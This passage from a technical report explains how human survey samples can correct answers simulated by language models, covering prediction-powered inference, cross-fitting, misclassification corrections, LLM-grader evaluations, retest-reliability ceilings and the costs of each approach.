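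Song and colleagues warn that researchers mostly can't test from the data whether the human sample is comparable with the file or whether the model is independent of the sample. It is therefore better to guarantee both by drawing the sample at random and keeping its answers away from the model.

Comparing S_n with S_N provides a partial check and needs no extra data. The two should differ only by chance. In the worked example they are 2 points apart, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 3 points. A gap of 12 points would suggest that the populations or the prompts differ. The check can't detect bias from people refusing to take part because of their opinions, since it uses no human answers.

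The rule against fitting allows a model trained on thousands of old surveys, including some with the same question. As Hullman and colleagues point out, PPI only requires that the model has not trained on the samples in the analysis. Memorised results inflate a model's score in a validation test, but with PPI they just make its errors smaller. Researchers who save money by using an old public survey as the human sample risk breaking the rule, because the model may have trained on those answers.

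### Sample splitting and cross-fitting

Researchers will often want to use the human sample to adapt a model to the question, but reusing the same answers for the correction can hide the model's errors. Suppose the model in the worked example had memorised all 200 answers but was no better than before at predicting anybody else's. Its errors in the human sample would be zero, so the correction with λ = 1 would be zero too. The estimate would be close to the uncorrected simulation's 68%, with a standard error of half a point, and the guarantee that comes with the correction would be false.

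Milder fitting causes the same problem to a lesser degree. Song and colleagues call it double-dipping, and in their housing data it produced intervals that were too narrow and contained the true value less often than stated. Trying fifty prompts and keeping the one that best matches the 200 people is also fitting.

The simplest remedy is sample splitting, in which researchers use some of the people to adapt the model and the rest to measure its error. This is valid, but an even split of the 200 people leaves only 100 to estimate the population share. That doubles the variance of the human part, so the adapted model needs a ρ² of more than 0.5, or a correlation above 0.71, just to match the plain average of all 200 answers.

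Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid most of this loss with cross-fitting. For example, the researchers could divide the 200 people into ten groups of 20 and fit the model ten times, leaving out a different group each time. Each version then predicts the answers of the group left out of its fitting. The researchers average the errors over all 200 people and use the result to correct the average of the ten versions' answers over the profile file. The estimate is unbiased because each person's error comes from a version fitted without that person's answer.

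Zrnic and Candès compared cross-fitting with splitting on data about Amazon deforestation, with satellite images in place of profiles and a few hundred labels from field visits. Cross-fitting gave narrower and more stable intervals. Splitting is less stable because its results depend on which labels end up in which part.

Cross-fitting has drawbacks too. Fitting a large language model ten times takes a lot of compute, though choosing among prompts ten times does not. Wei and Zhu add that the usual variance formula treats the model as fixed, so after cross-fitting it is valid only under further conditions, including close agreement between the versions fitted on different groups. An off-the-shelf model with a prompt written beforehand avoids both problems, which is one reason language models suit PPI.

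The tuning weight λ is a small exception to the rule, because researchers usually estimate it from the same people whose answers they are averaging. The corrected average is strictly unbiased only if λ is fixed in advance. The bias is negligible in large samples. For smaller ones, van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, recommend cross-fitting λ as well, and their software splits the human sample in half by default to do this.

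### An old idea from survey sampling

Survey statisticians used predictions in this way long before the method was called PPI. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) traces the approach to Cochran's work in 1942. In 1976, Cassel, Särndal and Wretman described what statisticians now call the difference estimator, which takes the average prediction over a whole population and adds the average error in a sample. This is the PPI estimate with λ = 1, as *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) explains and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues acknowledged in their first paper.

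The tuned version corresponds to the generalised regression estimator, whose weight is the slope of a regression of the true answers on the predictions, Cov(Y, f)/Var(f). PPI's λ differs only by the factor 1 + n/N, because PPI treats the profile file as a second sample with its own sampling error, whereas the older estimator assumes predictions for every member of the population.

This history supports the case for PPI. In this tradition, statisticians treat everybody's answer as a fixed number, and only the choice of whom to sample is random. The guarantee therefore comes from random selection and requires no theory of how the predictions arise. That is very useful with a language model, because nobody has a good theory of how its errors arise.

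Researchers disagree about how much PPI adds to the older methods. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic wrote that survey sampling techniques "do not use machine learning" and cover only simple quantities. The first claim was too strong, since *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) lists survey estimators based on regression trees from 2019 and on random forests from 2023. Song and colleagues are more cautious, saying that survey statisticians have concentrated on averages and totals, usually with a few characteristics they understand well, while work on PPI covers many kinds of quantities and accepts predictions from opaque models.

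The connection also suggests a tougher comparison than the worked example, against a human sample that pollsters have already weighted well. Pollsters' usual weighting by age or education corrects some of the same chance imbalances as S_N − S_n. Simulated answers then help only by predicting what the weighting variables don't, so the gain will often be smaller than the formula 1/(1 − ρ²) implies.

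### Differences between groups

A description of a population's values usually includes how views differ, such as by age or religion. Researchers often estimate these differences with a regression, whose coefficients measure how much the answer changes with each characteristic while the others stay the same. Uncorrected simulated answers can make these estimates badly misleading, even when most of the answers are right. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which machine-made labels were 90% accurate. A regression that used these labels had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The bias comes from errors that are related to the characteristic, which can cancel in the overall average and still distort the gap between groups.

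PPI corrects a linear regression in the same way as an average. Researchers regress the simulated answers on the characteristics in the profile file, regress the model's errors on the same characteristics in the human sample, and subtract the second set of coefficients from the first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the simulated gap between religious and non-religious people is 40 points in the profile file. In the human sample, the simulated gap is 38 points and the real gap is 22, so the model exaggerates the gap by 16 points, as a model that tends to stereotype would. Subtracting this error gives a corrected gap of 40 − 16 = 24 points.

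Medians and the coefficients of a logistic regression (the usual regression for yes-or-no outcomes), among other quantities, don't have such a simple formula. Researchers define them as the values that minimise an average loss, and PPI corrects that loss instead of the estimate. The original method had to test a fine grid of possible values, which becomes impractical with more than two or three coefficients. *PPI++* replaced the grid with a standard optimisation, so these regressions now take little computing time.

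The gain for a coefficient can differ from the gain for an average. A model may be good overall at predicting who supports a policy but contain no information about how support changes with age when education and income are held constant. Wei and Zhu therefore advise researchers to judge a model separately for each quantity they want to estimate.

### Mixed-subjects designs

Most of this theory is about analyzing data that researchers already have. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, apply it to planning a study. They treat human answers as the gold standard and simulated answers as additional observations that may or may not be informative. They propose a "PPI correlation" to measure how far the two are interchangeable, derive an effective sample size from it, and use both to choose the best mix of expensive human answers and cheap predictions. In *Using large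 language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka similarly treat predictions in experiments as auxiliary measurements, not as substitutes for participants.

To plan a study with van Loon and Kanopka's software, a researcher first runs a pilot, for example with 100 people, to estimate how well the predictions match human answers. In their demonstration, a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent, so the $5,000 budget would cover 1,000 people without predictions. Under the best plan for tuned PPI, the researcher surveys 960 people and spends the other $200 on 20,000 predictions. The result is as precise as surveying about 1,840 people without predictions.

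The predictions in the demonstration are artificial, and their correlations with the outcomes are between 0.6 and 0.8. With the correlation of 0.29 from the worked example, the same split of the budget would be equivalent to surveying only about 1,040 people. The predictions would still be worth more than they cost, because they are so cheap.

A developer who wants an alignment target that covers 500 questions would still have to ask people all 500, and a pilot for each would use up much of the saving. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes replacing the pilots with predictions of how much a model's errors will vary on each new question, based on earlier questions that both people and the model have answered. The developer can then assign more people to the questions where the simulation is likely to be poor. If some predictions are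 wrong, the developer will assign too many people to some questions and too few to others, which makes the estimates less precise. The correction still removes the bias, because it relies only on people's answers to the new questions.

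## The case for treating simulated answers as mismeasured data

Economists are used to faulty measurements. People misreport their incomes in surveys, for example, so researchers compare some of the reports with tax records and use the differences to correct their results. Some economists and political scientists would treat simulated answers the same way. They regard a simulated answer as an imperfect measurement of the answer a person would give, and ask how its errors relate to what the researcher wants to estimate.

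This approach often leads to the same correction as PPI, but it also gives conditions under which a researcher could do without one. It includes an older method, the misclassification correction, that might let a developer measure a model's error rates in one population and reuse them in others. That would be valuable for alignment because the developer wouldn't need a new human sample in every country.

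### When uncorrected answers would be good enough

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a black box because companies often keep its training data secret and nobody can describe its workings in terms that statistical theory could use. They assume the researcher has a trustworthy measurement procedure, such as reading documents or asking people, that is too expensive to apply to every case. They give two conditions under which a model's output could replace that procedure without correction.

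One condition is that there is no training leakage, which occurs when the items in a researcher's test are more likely than other items to have been in the model's training data, and the model does better on them as a result. To see how common this is, Ludwig and his co-authors gave GPT-4o the first half of the descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress. It completed 344 of them word for word. When told to ignore everything after each bill's date, it still completed 330. The same can happen with published survey results. As Hullman and colleagues point out, the largest commercial models tend to simulate people best, but their makers don't usually release the training data, so researchers can't check it for leakage.

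Random selection avoids this problem for a fixed list of questions. Suppose a developer lists 2,000 value questions and picks 100 at random to put to people. The model may have memorised the results for some of the 2,000, but the random 100 should contain a similar proportion of these, so the model's average error on the 100 is a fair estimate of its average error on the whole list. The estimate doesn't apply to questions outside the list.

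The other condition is that the model's errors leave the estimating equations unchanged. An estimating equation defines a quantity as the value that makes some average equal to zero. For example, a population share θ is the value that makes the average of Y − θ zero. Simulated answers give the same θ only if their errors average to zero. They give the same difference between two groups only if the average error is the same in both.

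High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose half of men and half of women support a policy, and a model's estimate for each group is always within 5 points of the truth. It could still put men at 55% and women at 45%, a 10-point gap where none exists. Ludwig and his co-authors prove that uncorrected output is safe for every population and every quantity only if the model reproduces the trusted measurement exactly.

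A developer who wants one national share only needs the errors to cancel in one equation, so defenders of uncorrected simulation could reply that this standard is too strict. But checking whether the errors cancel requires human answers to the same question, and a researcher who has those answers can use them to correct the estimate without collecting more data.

### Subtracting the error

Ludwig and his co-authors recommend the correction that PPI uses for linear regression, which measures the error in a random sample and subtracts it from the uncorrected coefficient.

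They tested this on congressional bills, which trained human coders had already sorted into 20 policy areas. They had four models label the same bills with a variety of prompts, and estimated how a bill's topic was related to its sponsor's party, its sponsor's ideology and the chamber it came from. In each trial, they drew 5,000 bills, pretended that only 250 of them had human labels, and calculated the coefficient with and without the correction. They ran 1,000 trials for every combination of topic, characteristic, model and prompt, and took the regression on the human labels for all 10,000 bills as the truth. The table shows how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficient, for the median combination and for a bad one (the fifth percentile):

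| Model | Uncorrected, median (%) | Uncorrected, bad case (%) | Corrected, median (%) | Corrected, bad case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82 | 38 | 93 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 64 | 93 | 90 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91 | 59 | 93 | 90 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78 | 39 | 93 | 91 |

With the better models, the typical uncorrected result was nearly as reliable as the corrected one, but the bad uncorrected results were much worse than the bad corrected ones. Uncorrected results also depended on the choice of prompt and model. For bills on government operations, the estimated difference between Democratic and other sponsors ranged from −1.4 to +0.3 percentage points across the middle 90% of prompt and model combinations, so a researcher could have reported a difference in either direction. After correction, every combination estimates the same quantity, so researchers have much less incentive to search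 for a convenient prompt.

The corrected coefficients were also always more accurate than those from the 250 human labels alone. This advantage may not carry over to surveys, because the models could read a description of each bill, much as the vision model could see each galaxy. Ludwig and his co-authors conclude that simulated subjects can amplify a small human sample but can't fully replace it.

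Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a similar correction called design-based supervised learning. It gives everybody in the file a pseudo-answer:

Ỹ = g + (R/π)(Y − g).

Here g is a prediction of the person's answer, R is 1 if the researcher asked the person and 0 if not, and π is the probability of being asked. If the researcher asks a random 200 of 10,000 people, π is 0.02. Someone with a prediction of 0.7 who answers no (Y = 0) gets a pseudo-answer of 0.7 − 50 × 0.7 = −34.3. That number is meaningless for one person, but the average over all 10,000 people is right because each person asked stands in for 49 others.

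When everybody has the same probability π of being asked, the average pseudo-answer is the PPI estimate with g in place of the raw simulated answer. The researcher obtains g from the model's answer and the person's characteristics by cross-fitting. The probabilities can differ between people, as long as they are known and greater than zero. For example, a developer could ask one in ten members of a small minority and one in a hundred of everybody else.

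Egami and colleagues motivated the method with the simulation described earlier, in which 90% accurate labels gave 95% intervals that contained the truth only about 40% of the time. They also estimated simple shares in 17 collections of texts that a language model had labelled. These are three of the results with 100 human labels:

| Task | Model's accuracy (%) | Uncorrected intervals containing the truth (%) | Typical error, uncorrected (points) | Typical error, human labels alone (points) | Typical error, corrected (points) |
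|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6 | 0.6 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3 | 67.2 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6 | 0.0 | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

For emotion, the uncorrected labels gave the smallest typical error, so advocates of validation are right that this can happen. But the model's accuracy was not enough to identify when it would happen, since the model was more accurate on misinformation and gave a far worse estimate there. Correcting the model's labels improved on human labels alone by as much as adding about 35% more human labels for misinformation and 4% more for toxicity.

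All of this assumes the trusted measurements are correct. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, consider coding projects where human coders make mistakes and an expert reviews only some of their work. They use the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then use the corrected labels to correct the model. This reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone. They define the truth as the label an expert review would assign. Opinion surveys need a similar definition. People are normally the authority on their own opinions, but the participants in Park's interview study didn't always give the same answers two weeks later, so a developer has to decide whether the target is what people say on the day or a more stable view behind it.

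### Noise and forecasts

Statisticians distinguish two types of measurement error, and they have opposite effects on how spread out the measurements are. In classical error, the measurement is the truth plus unrelated noise, as with a cheap thermometer:

f = Y + noise, so Var(f) = Var(Y) + Var(noise).

The measurements therefore vary more than the true values. In the other type, the truth is scattered around the measurement:

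Y = f + deviation, so Var(Y) = Var(f) + Var(deviation).

Statisticians call this Berkson error. According to *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013), it occurs when researchers assign an area's average exposure to everybody who lives or works there. *A joint Bayesian framework for missing data and measurement error* (2023) gives a similar example, in which everyone in a population is assigned one value although they differ. Forecasts have the same kind of error, so "prediction error" is a more descriptive name.

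A simulated respondent is much more like the area average than the thermometer. Suppose people with a certain profile give answers from 1 to 10 on whether abortion is justifiable, with an average of 4. The best forecast for each of them is 4, because nothing in the profile distinguishes one from another. Across a whole population, such forecasts vary only as much as the profile averages do, which is less than people's answers vary unless the profile completely determines the answer.

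So low variation in simulated answers doesn't by itself show that the model forecasts badly. In the Singapore study, the simulated answers on abortion had a third of the human standard deviation, or about 11% of the human variance. If they were the best possible forecasts from the profiles, this would mean that the 14 characteristics in each profile accounted for 11% of the variation in people's views, which is plausible. The mistake is to treat the forecasts as if they were people's actual answers. A model could match the human spread by drawing an answer at random in the right proportions for each profile, but the draws would add no information about anybody.

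Simulated answers aren't perfect forecasts. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) separates a prediction's error into model error, which comes from learning the wrong rule, and noise in the individual measurement. On divorce, the simulated mean in Singapore was about two points too high. A shortage of information about individuals can't explain that error, because perfect forecasts have the right average even when that information is limited.

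The type of error also determines the right remedy. To recover the true distribution from thermometer readings, a statistician removes the extra spread. Doing this to simulated answers would make an overly narrow distribution even narrower. Classical noise averages out within each group, so the gap between groups stays correct, but even perfect forecasts give the right gap only for characteristics in the profile. If the profile leaves out religion, religious and non-religious people with the same profile get the same forecast, and the simulated gap between them is too small. Researchers have found the opposite error, exaggerated gaps, when the profile does mention the group.

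### The misclassification correction

Rogan and Gladen published a method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses the test's sensitivity, which is the share of sick people who test positive, and its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. When a model simulates people's answers to a yes-or-no survey question, sensitivity is the share of their yes answers that the model reproduces, and specificity is the share of their no answers that it reproduces.

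Simulated yeses come partly from people who really say yes and partly from people who say no. If θ is the true share, the simulated share is

S = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (S + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the invented sample of 200 people from the PPI example, the model answered yes for 90 of the 110 people who said yes (a sensitivity of 0.818) and no for 40 of the 90 who said no (a specificity of 0.444). Correcting the 68% simulated share in the profile file for these error rates gives (0.68 + 0.444 − 1)/(0.818 + 0.444 − 1), or 47%. PPI with the tuning weight gave 54.4% from the same data.

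The large difference between these estimates comes from the denominator, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one whose answers have nothing to do with people's. Here it is 0.26, and dividing by that is the same as multiplying by 3.8. The simulated share was 70% among the 200 people and 68% in the file. With 70%, the formula would have given exactly 55%, the human share in the sample, so the two-point difference lowered the estimate by nearly eight points.

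Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 12 points, and its 95% interval runs from about 24% to 71%. The plain average of the 200 human answers has a standard error of 3.5 points. In this example, the corrected estimate uses 200 people and 10,000 simulated answers but is only about as precise as a random sample of 17 people.

The formula can also be written with the averages from the PPI section:

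θ = H + (S_N − S_n)/J.

This is the tuned PPI formula with a weight of 1/J, which is 3.8 here, while the weight that minimises the variance is 0.30. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives the same relationship starting from PPI. If the human sample comes from a different population and a researcher can assume only that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both, the PPI estimate is unbiased only if the weight is 1/J.

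That is the reason to accept such poor precision. Suppose only 30% of people in another country would say yes, but the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same there. The simulated share would be 63%, and the misclassification correction would bring it to 30%, using error rates from the original 200 people. Tuned PPI with the same 200 people would give 53%, because it starts from their average of 55% and adjusts it only slightly.

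### Error rates in a new population

A blood test responds to something in the patient's blood, so its sensitivity may be similar in Lagos and Stockholm. A simulated respondent's answer depends on a person's profile and has no direct connection to what that person thinks. The answer matches the person's view more often than chance only because people with certain profiles tend to hold certain views. The sensitivity and specificity of simulated answers therefore depend on the model, the mix of profiles in the population, and the opinions of people with each profile.

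To see the consequences, suppose the model in the worked example answers yes for everybody with one type of profile (140 of the 200 people) and no for everybody with the other type. Of the first type, 64% really say yes, and of the second, 33%. A developer now applies corrections from these 200 people to three new populations, with a very large profile file for each:

| New population | True share (%) | Simulated share (%) | Misclassification correction (%) | Tuned PPI (%) |
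|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity unchanged | 30 | 63 | 30 | 53 |
| Support 10 points higher in both types | 65 | 70 | 55 | 55 |
| Equal numbers of the two types, same opinions within each | 49 | 50 | −21 | 49 |

In the population with higher support, the profiles are the same as before, so the model gives the same answers and neither method can detect the change. Sensitivity moves only from 0.82 to 0.80 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.49, but these shifts make the misclassification correction wrong by 10 points because its denominator is so small.

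With equal numbers of the two types, the misclassification correction gives an impossible negative share. Tuned PPI gets the right answer because its weight is, in effect, the difference between 64% and 33%. Tuned PPI works when people with a given simulated answer hold the same views on average in both populations. The misclassification correction instead requires people with a given human answer to receive the same simulated answers in both populations. We would naturally expect this second condition to hold for thermometer-like errors. For forecasts from a profile, it would hold only if the mix of profiles and the opinions within each type changed together in just the right way.

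PPI doesn't need any of these assumptions if the developer draws a new random human sample from each population.

The misclassification correction works better when a model can read what a person has said or written. If thousands of people explain their views in their own words and a model sorts the explanations into categories, the text contains the evidence for the right category. The model's error rates may then be fairly stable, although they can still change with language or writing style. Simulations based on long interviews, like Park's, fall somewhere between this case and simulations based on an ordinary profile.

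### Evidence from model graders

Most recent comparisons of the two corrections come from a different setting, where a language model grades other AI systems' output and people check some of the grades. Graders can read what they are grading, so these tests should be relatively favourable to the misclassification correction.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples the Rogan–Gladen estimator is less precise than even untuned PPI unless the grader is perfect. They assume that people check the grades on a random sample of the same data, so estimates of the grader's errors don't have to carry over to a new population. For yes-or-no outcomes, tuned PPI is as precise as any standard estimator can be with the same data.

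The lost precision comes from Rogan and Gladen's formula, not from the misclassification model itself. The formula uses the human answers only to estimate error rates and leaves out the direct evidence that 55% of the 200 people said yes. Chen and colleagues also fitted the same model by maximum likelihood, which uses both kinds of information and is as precise as tuned PPI in large samples.

They then tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two AI responses. Two language models predicted the users' choices, with values of J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the researchers used the real choices for a random 10% of the comparisons (40 to 50). The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which is too wide to be useful, and 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI. The usual formula gives a width of about 25 points for 45 human choices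 alone, so tuned PPI did better than Rogan–Gladen but did not clearly improve on using just the human data.

Tuned PPI can also lose some precision for answers on a scale, because it assumes the average human answer rises in a straight line with the simulated one. In simulations where this wasn't true, Chen and colleagues got narrower intervals by estimating the average human answer separately for each simulated answer. On a ten-point values question, a small human sample may contain too few people at some points for this to work well.

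Fiedler examined whether graders' error rates are stable enough to reuse. He had two language models grade answers by two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology, one grader had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and the other had 0.18 and 0.53. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With shared error rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimator estimated that Gemma was 33 points less accurate using one grader and 22 points less accurate using the other, and neither interval included zero. The uncorrected grades had smaller errors. PPI with separate human labels for each model got the direction right but overestimated the difference, at about 14 or 15 points.

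Sharing error rates between the two models also gave a wrong result on maths questions, even though the rates there weren't detectably different. Gemma was only 0.3 points ahead, but the shared correction put it 6 to 9 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. If error rates vary this much for graders that can read the answers, it is hard to see why they would be stable for simulated respondents in different countries.

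A developer could at least test a correction before reusing it. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) developed a correction for a grader using one AI system's output, then used a small labelled sample from each of several other systems to check whether the average remaining error was zero. GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, so this tests agreement between models, not agreement with people. The correction worked for three similar systems. The check detected that it failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose trusted scores were on average 0.31 lower than the corrected grades.

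A failure that large is easy to detect, but smaller ones aren't. In the worked example, the average error measured on 50 people would have a standard error of about 8 points, so this check would usually miss a 10-point bias. A sample large enough to detect that bias would also be large enough to give a useful estimate for the new country, with or without PPI.

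## The case for using the human answers alone

If a developer needs a random human sample from every population anyway, the simplest option is to average the human answers and leave the model out. That average is already unbiased. PPI only removes bias that the simulated answers introduced, so adding the model can make the estimate more precise but not less biased.

In the worked example with 200 people, the simulated answers contributed very little. The human answers alone had a standard error of 3.52 percentage points, and tuned PPI reduced this to 3.38. But tuned PPI requires the researcher to assume that the profile file represents the same population as the sample, and a plain average of the human answers doesn't. With λ at 0.30, an error of a little over 3 points in the file's simulated share would bias the estimate by 1 point and cancel the gain.

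Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human respondents to estimate a model's bias reliably would be just as satisfied with the human answers alone. They think correcting the model's answers may not be worth the added complexity if the human sample is already large enough to answer the research question. They see a stronger case for correction on high-stakes topics such as health interventions, where precision is valuable and budgets are limited.

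### The cost of estimating the tuning weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic wrote that the intervals from tuned PPI "always improve on classical intervals", but their proof is for large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyzed small ones in *No Free Lunch*. The best λ depends on how strongly human and simulated answers correlate, which researchers have to estimate from the same small human sample. If the simulated answers are useless, the best λ is zero, but the estimated λ will almost never be exactly zero, so the simulation adds some noise to the result.

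For normally distributed answers and a very large profile file, the variance of tuned PPI is the variance of the human average multiplied by

[n − (n − 2)ρ²] / (n − 1).

This is less than 1 only if the correlation ρ exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.19 for 30 people and 0.10 for 100. The formula gives these effective sample size gains:

| Correlation | 30 people (%) | 100 people (%) | 500 people (%) | Very large sample (%) |
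|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 31 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.7 | 78 | 90 | 95 | 96 |

Using a simulation whose correlation falls below the threshold does little harm. With a correlation of zero, the multiplier is n/(n − 1), so using the simulation is like losing one respondent. Cross-fitting λ on two halves of the sample replaces n with n/2 in the formula. This raises the thresholds to 0.28 for 30 people and 0.14 for 100, and using a worthless simulation is then like losing two respondents. Mani and colleagues themselves consider correlations this high reasonable to expect when the sample isn't tiny.

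Survey answers aren't normally distributed, and the threshold can be higher for data that aren't. In a test on protein data, the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. At that correlation, the formula for normal data implies that cross-fitted PPI should beat the plain average from 8 labels onwards, but in the test it needed about 20.

A more serious problem is that researchers can't see the loss. The usual variance formula treats λ as known, and without cross-fitting it always gives a smaller variance than that of the human answers alone. With 30 people and a worthless simulation, it gives a variance about 3% lower on average than that of the human answers alone, although the true variance is about 3% higher. On the protein data, intervals that combined 20 labels with predictions contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels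 alone. Cross-fitting largely fixed this. A narrower interval from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the model helped.

### A ceiling set by people's inconsistency

Better models would raise the correlation, but only up to a point, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose a person's answer on a given day is a stable view T plus a fluctuation e that has nothing to do with it:

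Y = T + e.

The retest reliability r is Var(T)/Var(Y), the share of the variation in answers Y that comes from stable differences between people, T. Even with complete information about a person before the interview, a model could at best predict T, not the temporary fluctuation in Y. The squared correlation between predicted and actual answers, ρ², therefore can't exceed r, and simulated answers can increase the effective size of the human sample by at most a factor of 1/(1 − r).

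Researchers have estimated r for many survey questions by interviewing the same people at least three times, which helps to separate random fluctuation from real changes of mind. Antoun and Cernat (2026), in *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, analysed household surveys in seven countries. They found a reliability of about 0.94 for factual questions, such as household size, and 0.77 for self-assessments, such as satisfaction with life. They also cite an earlier estimate by Alwin of 0.66 to 0.68 for non-factual questions in the US General Social Survey. Hout and Hastings (2016) examined 293 core items of that survey, and more than half had a reliability below 0.70. Fifteen were below 0.40, most of them about discrimination or racial stereotypes. The corresponding ceilings are:

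| Questions | Reliability | Most that 100 people could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, seven countries | 0.94 | 1,670 |
| Self-assessments, seven countries | 0.77 | 430 |
| Non-factual, US | 0.67 | 300 |
| Least reliable US items | below 0.40 | below 170 |

Moral dilemmas appear to be among the less reliable questions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Researchers use choices like these to train AI systems on moral judgments. People almost never changed their answers when nearly everybody agreed on the patient, but on controversial pairs they departed from their usual choice 10–18% of the time. For one pair, the choices split 53% to 47% and people made their usual choice 86% of the time. This implies a ceiling of between two and three times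 the sample.

These ceilings are far above the gains of perhaps 18% that ordinary profiles allow. Hullman and colleagues also cite evidence that only a minority of people may hold coherent sets of political views, so even knowing somebody's other opinions may not help much. Inconsistency is a bigger problem for the hope that digital twins built from long interviews will make human samples almost unnecessary. On a typical attitude question, perfect twins would make a sample of 100 people as precise as one of 300. A perfect simulation used without correction would have no such limit, but nobody could know it was perfect without asking people.

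### What the gain is worth

Whether the gain justifies the work depends on the price of an interview. The prices here are assumptions, except for the cost of simulation. Suppose a ten-minute online survey with 20 questions costs $40 per respondent. Lam and colleagues estimated that a simulated respondent costs half a cent, so answers for 10,000 profiles would cost $50. A public census file may be free, but somebody has to match its categories to those in the survey, prepare the prompts and analyse the results. If this takes 40 hours at $75 an hour, adding the model costs $3,050 in total.

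| Average correlation | Value of the gain with 100 people | Value of the gain with 1,000 people | People needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $120 | $1,600 | 1,900 |
| 0.3 | $340 | $3,900 | 800 |
| 0.5 | $1,200 | $13,200 | 240 |

A developer with only 100 respondents should spend the money on more interviews. At a correlation of 0.3, $3,050 would pay for 76 more respondents, but the simulation is worth fewer than nine. The calculation also somewhat overstates the simulation's value, because an extra respondent improves the estimate for every question, whereas simulated answers help only with questions the model can predict.

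If interviews were more expensive, at $400 each, perhaps because interviewers had to visit people at home, a sample of about 90 would be enough to cover the cost at the same correlation. PPI therefore suits large or expensive surveys better than the small, cheap ones people often recommend it for.

### Rivals that need no language model

A developer who has a profile file can also use it without a language model. The best-known method is poststratification, which divides the sample into groups, averages the answers in each, and weights the groups by their true shares of the population:

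θ = Σ W_k H_k,

where W_k is group k's share of the population and H_k is the average answer of its members in the sample. Suppose half of all adults are under 50, but by chance a random sample of 200 includes 110 of them. If 40% of the younger and 60% of the older respondents say yes, the plain average is 49%. Giving the two age groups equal weight corrects it to 50%.

Age accounts for about 4% of the variation in these answers, so adjusting for it improves the estimate about as much as adding 7 people to the sample. Each additional group reduces that gain by roughly one respondent, because the researcher has to estimate another average from the same sample.

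A language model may add very little after poststratification. Suppose everything in the profile accounts for 8% of the variation in the answers, and a few groups based on age and education account for 6%. Poststratification alone then gives a gain of about 6%, and even a perfect simulation could add only about 2% more.

Researchers can also train an ordinary statistical model on earlier waves of the same survey and use its predictions in PPI in place of simulated answers. Wei and Zhu found that such models improved precision more than language models did. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* points out that a model with an explicit formula also lets researchers check which characteristics lead to poor predictions. With a language model, they can only compare its errors across groups in the human sample.

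Language models have an advantage when a question is new. A statistical model would have to estimate how a dozen characteristics relate to the answers, and 100 people are too few to do that well. A language model has already combined each person's characteristics into one prediction, so the researcher needs to estimate only λ.

This prior knowledge is much more useful for some questions than for others. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measured how many records from a US household survey a model had to be trained on to predict as accurately as GPT-4. One type of model, a random forest, needed at least 590 records for home ownership, 41 for drinking and 17 for hourly wages. For smoking, they couldn't rule out that a single record was enough. GPT-4 is an old model and none of these outcomes is an opinion, but the results suggest that a developer can't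 assume a language model knows much about a given question.

### Gains across thousands of questions

The main reply to the sceptics is that most of the $3,000 is a one-off cost. Suppose a developer wants to cover 2,000 questions with 100 surveys of 20 questions, and each survey has 1,000 respondents. At $40 per respondent, the interviews cost $4 million. If the simulated answers had an average correlation of 0.3 with the human ones, they would add as much precision as another $390,000 of interviews, and generating them would cost about $5,000. This would be worthwhile even if preparing each new survey took several hours. Wei and Zhu similarly describe the gains as modest for a single estimate but "meaningful at survey scale".

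The savings add up across questions, but the precision of each estimate improves only slightly. For a question that divides people evenly, the standard error would fall from 1.58 to 1.51 points. A developer could instead interview about 910 people per survey and keep the original precision. That is a reason to use PPI in a large programme of surveys, though each survey would still need a large human sample.

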